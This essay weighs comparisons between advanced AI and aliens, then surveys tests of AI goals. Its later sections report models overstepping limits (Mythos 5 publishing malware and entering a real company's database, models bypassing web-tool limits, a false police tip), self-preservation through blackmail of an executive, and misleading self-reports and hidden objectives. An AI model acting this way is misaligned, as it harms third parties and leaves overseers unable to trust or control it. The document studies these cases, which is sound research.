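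An argument with so few assumptions can't support a very strong conclusion. One reader, Ethan Heilman, objected that everything carries some risk, and that people need to know how large this one is and when it would arise. He guessed that the aliens would probably cause no disaster for about two hundred years and might help with more urgent dangers, but that the risk would grow as their population approached 100,000. Dynomight agreed that anyone recommending a policy would have to compare its risks and rewards. Dynomight thinks the risk from AI is quite large, but accepts that the argument does not show this.

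Kind (2025), in *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, considers the comparison flawed because people can shape an AI in ways they could never shape an alien civilisation. This difference is important, but it is reassuring only to the extent that developers can produce the motives they want. Based largely on how humans treat other species, Kind also lists ways aliens might harm humans, including destroying their habitat, bringing disease and using their bodies for raw materials. Kind thinks most of these are unlikely, and that deliberate cruelty in particular sounds more like a human idea than something to expect from a truly foreign form of life.

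According to Klaes (2010), the physicist Stephen Hawking thought that life elsewhere could well be as territorial and predatory as most creatures on Earth, and that these instincts would survive even in a very advanced species roaming the galaxy in massive ships. The comparison with colonial conquest is much older. Evolving Thoughts' *alienus a me puto* traces the hostile alien of fiction back to *The War of the Worlds*, in which Wells asked what would happen if somebody arrived with technology far beyond Britain's.

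Turchin's example is the European conquest of the Americas. Germs from Europe and Asia devastated the native populations. Europeans then conquered and enslaved some of the survivors, committed genocide against others, and made most of the rest adopt their religion and languages. Turchin doubts that moral progress would make aliens safer. Even visitors who held all life sacred might find human customs repugnant and impose their own, and visitors who thought humans were mismanaging the planet might cut the human population to 500 million.

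An obvious objection to the comparison is that Europeans wanted what the Americas had, while aliens might have little reason to come here for what Earth has. Scientific American's *Alien horror* asks whether people would mount an expedition to Mars if it had mahogany forests and seas full of bluefin tuna, when it would be cheaper to grow the trees and farm the fish at home. The article considers colonisation perhaps the best reason to expect hostile aliens, but still not a very good one. A reader of Turchin's essay added that for every suitable planet with a technological species there might be a hundred without one, so settlers would do better to avoid the inhabited ones. The objection is weaker for an AI, which would already be here.

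Others find reassurance in species that share a habitat. Some species benefit from each other. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves hunt rodents among them, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. Other species mostly avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Humans hardly think about most species in the sea. Extermination is rare in all these relationships, and greater power need not make it more common, because power can make it easier to avoid or cooperate with a rival as well as to destroy it.

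The point about power is sound, but the count of relationships is misleading. Most pairs of species barely affect each other, whereas a powerful AI on Earth could need the same things as humans. The count also leaves out extinct species, such as New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds that died out within a few centuries of the first people's arrival. The monkeys and wolves, by contrast, had a long time to get used to each other. Being useful to humans is also not always good for the members of a species, as the lives of most farmed chickens show.

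The conditions that protect strangers in a city can be used to test all of these comparisons.

| Case | Similar minds | Similar power | Shared law or reputation | Need for each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers in a city | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Aliens with an IQ of 300 | Unknown | Unknown at first, probably not later | No | Unknown |
| Europeans in the Americas | Yes | No | Very little | Some, mostly on the conquerors' terms |
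| Species sharing a habitat | Varies | Often not | No | Sometimes |
| Current AI systems | Partly | No, humans are stronger | Yes, through their developers and users | Yes |
| AI far stronger than humans | Disputed | No | Only if the AI accepts it | Not once machines can replace human work |

Several of the conditions that make strangers safe also apply to current AI systems, which is a reason to expect most dealings with them to be peaceful. Few of those conditions would apply to an AI far stronger than humans, which would be more like the conquerors in everything except its mind. That difference matters a great deal, because human desires for land, wealth and converts explain much of what the conquerors did.

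A comparison can disprove a general rule by providing a counterexample. Strangers in a city rarely attack, which disproves the rule that agents with unknown motives usually do. The conquest of the Americas disproves the rule that people are safe from anyone who shares their nature. But a comparison can provide a probability for a new case only if the causes of the old outcome are also present in the new case. The homicide rate is a good guide to the danger from strangers on tomorrow's commute because they will live under the same laws and need the same shops as today's strangers. It would be a poor guide to the first meeting with an alien, even if the alien turned out to be friendly.

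### Gentleness and caution

A comparison also affects how people approach an unfamiliar mind. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith discusses what he calls the "second species" argument, that advanced AIs would be like another intelligent species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He finds the argument useful but very far from airtight. He also regrets that it presents a new kind of mind only as a threat or competitor, when meeting one could inspire wonder and might call for care.

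Carlsmith's first example is the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which the filmmaker Craig Foster visits an octopus every day until she reaches out and touches his hand. Foster had little to fear from her, so Carlsmith adds the film *Arrival*, in which scientists meet aliens who may be much more powerful than humans. Through a transparent barrier, one scientist shows the aliens a whiteboard with the word "human" on it, and an alien answers by spraying a pattern of ink. The scientists don't know what the pattern means or what the aliens want, but the two sides have begun to communicate.

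Carlsmith then discusses *Grizzly Man*, a documentary about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears, petted and talked to them, and refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site thought Treadwell had behaved as if he were among people in bear costumes. The film's director, Werner Herzog, saw only a "half-bored interest in food" in the faces of the bears in Treadwell's footage, and no kinship or mercy.

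Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures but wrong to assume that they saw him the same way. He also thinks Herzog goes too far in making the bears seem like empty machines, as people sometimes do when they imagine an AI that turns everything into paperclips. An AI's attempt to kill people would not show whether it was conscious. Enemy soldiers have fears and families, but it can still be right to fight them. Carlsmith wants people to be able to sympathize with a possible enemy while still defending themselves. Treadwell could have used an electric fence, which would have done the bears little harm, without changing how he felt about them.

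In his essay on Hanson, Carlsmith accepts that humans have often mistaken people who were merely different for dangerous ones, and that fear of AI could repeat this mistake. But he argues that if a man named Bob differs from his neighbours in that he likes to murder, they have good reason to keep him away from power. This example assumes that the neighbours know Bob's motives, and nobody yet knows the motives of a future AI.

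Carlsmith expects AIs to be harder to judge than bears. Developers train AIs to seem human, and an AI may also have reasons to appear more human and more attached to people than it is. He expects some AIs to be funny, gracious and extremely perceptive about people. Treadwell had to imagine that the bears returned his affection, whereas an AI could tell him that it did, and he would still have to find out whether that was true.

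## What can be said about the motives of extraterrestrials?

There are no confirmed observations of extraterrestrials, so predictions have to rest on general claims about what agents want and on what people have failed to see. Careful writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same few facts.

### Scenarios without probabilities

One cautious approach is to list what could happen without estimating how likely each outcome is. The main scenarios from Baum and colleagues are as follows.

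| Outcome for humans | Main scenarios |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | People learn that aliens exist; aliens share knowledge or help with problems such as hunger and disease; humans defeat hostile aliens |
| Neutral | Aliens hide, escape notice, don't want to talk or are too far away; people notice them but find them dull or a mild nuisance |
| Intentional harm by selfish aliens | They eat, enslave or attack humans |
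| Intentional harm by universalist aliens | They remove humans to make better use of Earth, or to protect others |
| Unintentional harm | Disease, invasive species, accidents, runaway AI or probes, dangerous information, cultural collapse |

In this scheme, a selfish civilisation values only its own lives and welfare, while a universalist one values something, such as life or happiness, wherever it occurs. Even a universalist civilisation could be dangerous to humans. If it wanted as many lives as possible, it might conclude that Earth's resources could support more lives without people.

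Some of the most familiar fears, such as aliens eating or enslaving humans, look weak. A civilisation that can cross interstellar space has presumably solved its food and labour problems, and Earth's organic molecules might not even nourish it. Other selfish motives are harder to dismiss, such as wanting religious converts or customers. Baum and colleagues also quote a suggestion by the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan that aliens might value some rare talent humans don't know they have, much as people keep seals in captivity partly for their ability to balance balls on their noses.

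In some of the unintentional scenarios, the aliens' own motives hardly matter. A kind civilisation could lose control of an AI, or of probes that copy themselves, and the way those machines treated humans would then depend on the machines' goals.

Baum and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios for contact, because there are no data on extraterrestrials and any extrapolation from humans may be biased. They accept that they therefore cannot weigh the risks of contact against the benefits. They still consider the list of scenarios useful preparation, since a real encounter might resemble one of them.

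### Silence and survival

Baum and colleagues judge it less likely that aliens would destroy humanity for lack of resources, because we have found no sign of them. If a civilisation could keep growing exponentially across the galaxy, we would probably have noticed it by now. Baum and colleagues infer that such growth probably can't last, so a civilisation that has survived for a long time has probably learned to live within its resources. The exception is a civilisation that expands at the fastest rate it can sustain, which would probably consume Earth's resources when it arrived.

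This argument tells us about aliens only if there are any. Silence has several possible explanations, and some of them say nothing about motives.

| Explanation | Why people have seen nothing | What it would suggest about motives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there | There is nothing to see | Nothing |
| Nobody is near | Signals and ships have not arrived, or are too faint | Very little |
| Deliberate non-interference | Civilisations leave Earth alone on purpose | Curiosity or respect, at least for now |
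| Concealment from everyone | Civilisations hide from possible enemies | Fear |
| Hidden surveillance | Visitors hide from the people they are watching | Curiosity, suspicion or both |

The apparent emptiness of the sky is evidence against a crowded universe, but perhaps not overwhelming evidence. In *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, Magnus Vinding estimates that a universe with about one advanced civilisation for every hundred large galaxies would have at least a 5% chance of looking roughly as empty as ours. If a universe with no such civilisations would certainly look this empty, the observation lowers the odds of the populated universe by a factor of at most 20. Someone who initially gave the populated universe a 50% probability should still give it at least about 5%.

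The lack of any attack on Earth is weak evidence about extraterrestrials' motives, because only the inhabitants of surviving planets can observe it. Suppose hunters have destroyed 99 of every 100 planets with life before anyone there studied astronomy. Astronomers on the remaining planets would all find that nothing had destroyed their world, just as they would in a galaxy without hunters.

Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if they had hit him. But Earth's survival is at best evidence against hunters that strike early, not against those that wait until a species becomes a threat.

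### Watching rivals and removing them

Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, predicts that aliens would have this kind of patience. In his dual-goals hypothesis, he derives a more specific aim from each of two convergent instrumental goals, survival and resources.

An advanced civilisation could probably escape most natural disasters, even the death of its star, so Lane thinks the worst remaining danger would come from other civilisations. It would therefore look for them and stop any that might become a threat. Moving materials between stars would take more effort than producing them at home, so only information would be worth collecting, and a living planet is full of it. For example, the inventor of Velcro got the idea from burdock seeds that stuck to his clothes, and a planet without hooked seeds might never produce anything similar.

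In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane imagines the civilisation's policy as an agreement between Defenders, who care mostly about safety, and Explorers, who also want to learn. Both would favour spying in secret, because a species that discovered the spies might interfere with them or broadcast their location to a stronger enemy. The discovery would also change the species' culture, making it less informative.

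The civilisation could spy by sending out probes that build more probes from local materials. At 1% of the speed of light, they could spread through the galaxy in about five million years, which is a short time given that the typical habitable planet is two billion years older than Earth. A probe near Earth would collect information until humans became too dangerous, and then end the threat, though not necessarily by killing everyone.

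Lane thinks this fits the evidence better than the dark forest hypothesis does, because a civilisation that cared only about safety could have destroyed life here long ago. That argument relies on Earth's survival, so it has the weakness just described. It is also unclear why the watchers would wait. Lane argues that a civilisation expecting to outlive its star would take tiny threats very seriously. If it valued its survival a billion times as much as a year's information from Earth, watching for another year would be worthwhile only if doing so raised the chance of its destruction by less than one in a billion. Lane answers that a probe already in place could judge the danger and act quickly, but that would require the probe to make almost no mistakes.

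A more basic problem is that Lane assumes, for his analysis, that the civilisation's only goals are survival and resources. A civilisation with some scruple about killing, like Thorstad's about robbing banks, might warn its rivals or accept a little more risk. Lane sees no reason to expect an alien society's ethics to extend to other planets, which is a reason not to rely on its kindness but doesn't show that it would kill.

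The hypothesis is also hard to test. It predicts that people will find no alien beacons or colonies, but so does the hypothesis that nobody is there. Lane proposes ranking reports of unexplained objects by how well they resist ordinary explanations, then checking whether the most resistant ones show the behaviour he predicts, such as avoiding cities. A positive result would be ambiguous, because secret military aircraft might behave the same way.

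### Visitors who stay mostly hidden

Other writers have asked what could motivate visitors who usually hide but occasionally let people see them. One can assess their arguments about motives without deciding whether extraterrestrials have ever visited.

In *Explaining all the weird UFO aliens*, the economist Robin Hanson infers the motives of extraterrestrial visitors from their behaviour. Such visitors would probably be millions of years ahead of humans and could have colonised the galaxy. Since they evidently haven't, Hanson infers that they either don't want to or enforce a rule against it. Humans might one day break such a rule, which would give the visitors a reason to come. The surest way to prevent this would be to destroy or conquer humanity. Since they haven't done so, Hanson concludes that they must prefer persuasion.

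Hanson suggests extraterrestrial visitors are trying to domesticate people, as people domesticated animals by getting them to treat humans as high-status members of their group. The visitors would show enough to seem impressive and peaceful but hide any details that humans might hate. He expects they would have a harsher plan in case this failed.

In *On UFO as Aliens Priors* (2021), Hanson estimates the probability of such visitors before considering any sightings. He gives each of four steps at least a 10% chance, assuming the steps before it have happened:

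- Life on Earth came from a source that also seeded nearby stars.
- One of those stars produced a long-lived civilisation well before now.
- That civilisation chose not to expand, and came here to stop humans from expanding.
- It allows people to glimpse it while it waits.

Multiplying the four gives at least 1 in 10,000.

Many readers objected to the last 10%, because they could think of no goal that such conduct would serve well. Hanson replied that even human societies often behave in ways that are hard to explain, so nobody should be confident about what an alien society would do. One reader answered that ignorance of the aliens' goals should make any specific conduct less likely, unless it would serve a wide range of goals. This seems right, because although ignorance is a good reason not to rule out strange behaviour, we have to spread the probability over a huge number of strange behaviours,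 so each one is unlikely.

*Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023) reproduces a statement in which Yudkowsky rejects the idea that UFOs are alien visitors. He describes betting $150,000 to $1,000 that no past sighting would prove within five years to have a worldview-shattering origin, a bet that is favourable only if the chance is below about 0.7%. He admits he is very uncertain about alien minds, but he thinks nearly all of them would behave in one of three ways. Aliens who wanted to hide would succeed, since they could spy with robots the size of bacteria. Aliens who wanted to help openly would not let people die of cancer. Aliens who wanted neither would have harvested the Solar System for matter and energy.

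The harvesting claim relies on the same instrumental goal as Lane's argument, the pursuit of resources, but leads to the opposite prediction. Lane thinks an advanced civilisation would need little extra material and would avoid founding colonies, because colonies would be easy to detect and might become rivals. Which prediction is right depends on whether the civilisation has a goal that more matter and energy would always serve, and we can't infer that from instrumental convergence alone.

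Vinding replied that Yudkowsky's three cases leave out mixed motives. Visitors might usually hide but sometimes show themselves, perhaps to test how people react, to get people used to them, or to prevent a nuclear war that would spoil their research. They might leave the Solar System intact to avoid attracting attention from other civilisations. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (2023), Vinding argues that information about how life develops would be useful for many goals. A civilisation that wanted this information would have a reason both to come and to stay out of sight.

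Vinding also argues that we should take our own existence into account. Suppose there is a 10% chance that aliens have reached Earth. If they have, there is a 90% chance that they are the kind that would have used up the Solar System by now, a 9% chance that they hide perfectly and a 1% chance that they hide imperfectly. Because the Solar System is still here, we can rule out the first kind, and the chance that any visitors are imperfect hiders rises from 1% to 10%. But the chance that there are visitors at all falls from 10% to about 1.1%. Vinding's argument therefore makes odd conduct less surprising if there are visitors, but it only raises the overall probability of imperfect hiders from 0.1% to 0.11%.

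### The case of 3I/ATLAS

On 1 July 2025, astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third confirmed object to enter the Solar System from interstellar space. Within weeks, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) examined whether it was an alien craft in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* They found it odd that its path passed so close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, which they gave a probability of about 0.005%. They also found it odd that it had come from a direction that made it hard to detect sooner, and that it showed no sign of releasing gas as comets do.

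They then considered what a craft might be here to do. A hostile purpose concerned them most, and they noted that it would be the more likely purpose if the dark forest hypothesis were true. They added that the hypothesis would neatly explain why nobody had detected alien signals.

*The Loeb Scale* (2025) describes a scale for classifying interstellar objects, named after the astronomer Avi Loeb, one of the paper's three authors. Level 0 is for objects that behave like natural icy bodies. The paper placed 3I/ATLAS at Level 4 and recommended intensive observation. It also noted that Hibberd and colleagues had called their own work largely a pedagogical exercise and thought the object was most likely natural.

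Even if we accept the 0.005% figure, the path was weak evidence of technology. Suppose one interstellar object in a million is a craft, and every craft would take such a path. One natural object in 20,000 would also take it, so a million objects would include about 50 natural objects and one craft on such a path. Each of these would have about a 2% chance of being the craft. The path is probably even weaker evidence than this suggests, because people who look for oddities in an object after discovering it will usually find some.

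The case for hostility is even weaker. A scientific probe would have at least as much reason as a warship to pass three planets, so we could not infer the motive from the path. The suspicion of hostility came from the dark forest hypothesis, but the silence cited in support of that hypothesis is equally consistent with an empty galaxy.

Later observations removed one of the oddities. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) reports that the object has mostly typical comet features, including a coma, the cloud of gas and dust around a comet's core. The team observed it on 18 December 2025, the day before its closest approach to Earth, and found no candidate signals down to about 0.1 watts, less than a mobile phone can transmit. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (Li, Tao and Zhang,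 2026) also reports nothing credible from observations with a large Chinese radio telescope on four dates between October 2025 and January 2026. *Periodic Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) mentions two more telescopes that found no credible signal, but notes that an artificial transmitter need not be on all the time.

The comet features are evidence against any kind of craft, but the lack of signals is evidence only against a craft that transmits. Under the dark forest hypothesis, a hostile craft would stay silent. Anyone who inferred hostility from the silence in July therefore had no reason to reconsider when it continued in December.

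## What do tests reveal about the goals of current AI systems?

Researchers can test the goals of AI models directly by questioning a model, watching what it chooses, examining its internal numbers while it works, or giving it a secret goal and seeing whether other people can find it. They have found little sign that current models aim to hurt anyone, but a good deal of recklessness in pursuit of assigned tasks. They have also found that a model's motives are easy to misread.

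### Asking the model

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first considered the break-ins an honest mistake, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September and said it should not have relied only on the models' statements about their beliefs.

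The case that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5 and was separate from the attack during UK AISI's test. The model's task was to retrieve secret data from a fictional company. To do so, it published malicious software in the public repository from which people install most Python programs. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly described all this as part of a simulation.

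To check whether Mythos 5 could have identified the outputs it received as real, the investigators showed each one to a separate copy of the model without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1% as real during the incident.

The investigators also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, about 88% of its replies said they might. Fewer than 200 actions later, this had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero by the time the model published the software. Its answers depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked in the ordinary way, but 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not see. When it admitted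 some risk and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Some of these answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. But Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It may have been more like a person who has already decided what to do and reads every new fact as support. A model's explanation of its conduct is good evidence of its motive only if the model knows why it acted and reports this truthfully. Mythos 5 may have neither known why it acted nor reported it truthfully.

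### Asking it to choose

A more systematic approach is to have a model make many small choices and look for a pattern. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described pairs of outcomes to language models and asked which outcome they preferred. They then looked for a set of values that would explain the answers. Each outcome has a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

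P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two variances add up to 1, an outcome whose average utility is one unit higher is chosen over the other about 84% of the time.

A model without stable preferences would fit this formula badly, since it might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models fit the formula better and made such circular choices less often. Some of the values they inferred were disturbing. For instance, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than lives in others.

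Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that results like this depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues had required GPT-4o to pick one of two options. When Khan and colleagues also let it say that it had no preference, it usually did.

The criticism does not account for the consistency, since random answers would not become more consistent as models got larger. But a model could give consistent answers without wanting any of the outcomes, if it ranked them by how good they usually sound in human writing. To find out whether a stated preference is a goal, researchers have to check whether the model acts on it.

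### Putting it in tempting situations

In one of the best-known experiments of this kind, in 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The emails suggested that the company would shut the model down and that an executive was having an affair. In one run, the model threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested, most often when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals.

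This looks like Bostrom's instrumental reason for survival, but the model may instead have recognised a familiar kind of story and continued it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic came to favour something close to the second explanation. Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says newer models no longer behave this way. Under the first explanation, a model should resist shutdown whenever resistance would help its goal, even in a setting that resembles no story, whereas under the second it should resist mainly when the setting suggests the role of a villain.

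Summerfield and colleagues (2025) think researchers have been too quick to choose between such explanations. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers took this for a new word, but she may simply have been naming the water and then the bird. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming: it relies on striking anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms that assume human-like motives. They also object to scenarios that come close to telling the model to misbehave.

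A more recent attempt to measure motives has better statistics but shares that last problem. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 tasks covering three factors: misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. Misaligned motive has five parts: curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over humans, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety. The framework multiplies the three factor scores, so a model that scored zero on any one would score zero overall.

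Huang and colleagues compared this score with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases. A failure meant that the model carried out a harmful aim and an AI monitor missed it. The correlation between the models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, which means the score accounts for about 70% of the variation. The correlation fell to 0.57, or about a third of the variation, when they compared individual scenarios as well as models.

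The score therefore seems useful for predicting which models will fail such tests, but less useful for inferring their motives. In one scenario, the agent was instructed to keep a secret copy of a dangerous program that it was supposed to delete. In another, an agent short of memory shut down a competing program after receiving instructions that described shutdowns and fights over resources as common. A model that fails these cases may want power, or it may just do as it is told. The difference may not matter much to a company choosing a model, but it is crucial for predicting what the model would do without such instructions.

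### Changing one detail at a time

One answer to Summerfield and colleagues is to follow up a striking anecdote with an experiment. Investigators at Anthropic went back to the moments before Mythos 5 did harm, edited what it had just seen, and let it continue from there many times.

| What the investigators added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs that its target was real | It said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
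| A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet | It never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| A reminder of which systems the task covered, just before its next action | It stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of reruns |

Without any reminder, it never stopped. The investigators found a similar pattern in two other incidents and call it a momentum effect.

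Signs that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 said but hardly affected what it did. This suggests it had not made an honest mistake, since those signs should then have made it attack less often. But it was probably not completely indifferent to real-world harm either, because the plain statement stopped it from using its original route. The results fit an agent that gives some weight to avoiding real harm, but only when it has no room to doubt that the harm is real.

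The results in the table could have other explanations. The plain statement may have worked because it resembled warnings that models learn to obey in training, not because of what it implied about victims. The reruns also began in the middle of a long attack, so some of the later behaviour may have been a continuation of the earlier behaviour. Still, these experiments narrow down the possible motives much more than the record of the attack does, because a model's motive is generally easier to infer from what changes its behaviour than from the behaviour alone.

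### Looking inside

Researchers can't distinguish an agent's goals from its mistakes by behaviour alone, so they have tried to read a model's beliefs from its activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, could find its way across grids of different sizes. All its moves were optimal in open grids, but only two-thirds were in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidents of layout.

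The model was less reliable when the grid contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key about 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is a small example of how training can leave a model drawn to something nobody told it to seek. It is hard to say whether that attraction amounts to a goal or is only a habit.

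The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to decode GPT-OSS-20B's internal map of the maze, square by square, from its activations. The decoded maps were blurred but usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves. But the result supports the view that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

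The activations also contained traces of a plan. From them, the researchers could predict the model's next five moves 7.3% of the time before it had reasoned about its route, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. After it had reasoned, they could predict its next move more often (66% instead of 42%), but its longer plans became harder to decode.

Finding information in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. When Arghal and colleagues altered activations in one layer, in the places where they had read the maps, the model's choices did not change. They could change its choices only by altering all the layers at once. The researchers had also assigned the goal in this study and could check it. Finding an unknown goal would be harder, because nobody would know what to train the second network to look for.

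Anthropic used a tool that needs less advance knowledge because it turns a model's activations into a paragraph of plain English. Its output can include fabrications, so the investigators gave weight to it only when another method supported it. Even then, they concluded only that Mythos 5's statements may sometimes have been inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. They still trust the model's own reasoning and answers more than these tools, mainly because researchers have more experience with such reasoning and answers.

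### Finding a planted goal

With all these methods, when a study concludes that a model has some goal, there is usually no known answer to check that conclusion against. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by training a version of Claude to have a goal they had chosen. The goal was to do whatever the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even when users would not want it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 quirks of those scoring systems, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they rewarded it for exploiting most of the quirks. The model went on to exploit some that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

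Four teams then investigated the model without being told about its hidden aim. The three with access to its internal workings and training data all found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, as an ordinary user would, and did not find it.

These results give a rough estimate of how reassuring a clean audit would be. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit would find such a goal 75% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.7%. But the 75% figure is the success rate of four teams on one model. If the detection rate were only 30%, a clean result would lower the chance only to 7.2%.

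Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) tested auditing more widely in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. An AI investigator examined the models with different sets of tools and did best with those that used other AI models to generate a wide variety of questions. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but less than the first audit might suggest, and several tools that worked well on their own did little to help the investigator. Planted behaviours were easier to expose in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour.

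That last result matters because a goal can also arise by accident in ordinary training, without anyone planting it. Such a goal might be easier to find than the planted ones, since no one would have taught the model to hide it, or harder, since it could be vague, spread across many situations, or unlike anything the auditors thought to look for.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes all the behavioural evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the situation in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software, and ran two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, through it. They took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but in every one of those runs the model had first stated, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. A model may therefore behave badly in a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave well because it thinks somebody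 is checking, so either result is weak evidence of what it would do if it were sure that the situation was real.

### Hostile, indifferent or single-minded?

Real incidents avoid part of this problem, because the people affected are real even if the model doubts it. Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less serious cases. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company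 did not disclose how many incidents it had found or how many records it had reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out how common such conduct is.

The sensitive form was a police appeal for information about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it left the name and contact fields blank.

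Haiku 4.5 may have filled in the form because its task was to use a page with a form that called for an answer. If a person had done the same, one might suspect malice or an attempt to protect the killer. The published accounts don't establish whether the model understood that detectives would read its answer.

Three kinds of agent could behave this way. A hostile agent wants people to come to harm. An agent that is indifferent to a rule gives it no weight. A single-minded agent may give the rule some weight but cares much more about finishing its task. These agents would respond differently to changes in their situation.

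| Motive | A harmless method works equally well | Someone cancels the task | Someone clearly restates the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | It still prefers the harmful method | It looks for other ways to do harm | It obeys only if disobeying would not pay |
| Indifference to the rule | It has no preference | It stops | It carries on unless it expects a penalty |
| Single-minded pursuit of the task | It prefers the harmless method | It stops | It may stop, depending on how much the task matters to it |

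The October cases give no evidence that the models were hostile. In each case, breaking the rule got the model something its task required, and no account describes a model going out of its way to cause damage. A hostile agent biding its time could have behaved the same way, but so could an agent with any other motive. Nobody has published reruns of these cases, which makes it much harder to tell whether a model was indifferent to the rule or single-minded about its task. A model that takes data without paying the fee may consider the fee irrelevant, or may consider it a reason to stop, but a weaker one than its reason to finish.

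There is better evidence about the more serious incidents. When a reminder of its task's limits appeared just before its next action, Mythos 5 usually stopped. An agent wholly indifferent to those limits would have had no reason to. An older model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was allowed. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Both models seem to have cared somewhat about the rules, but neither checked whether it was breaking them.

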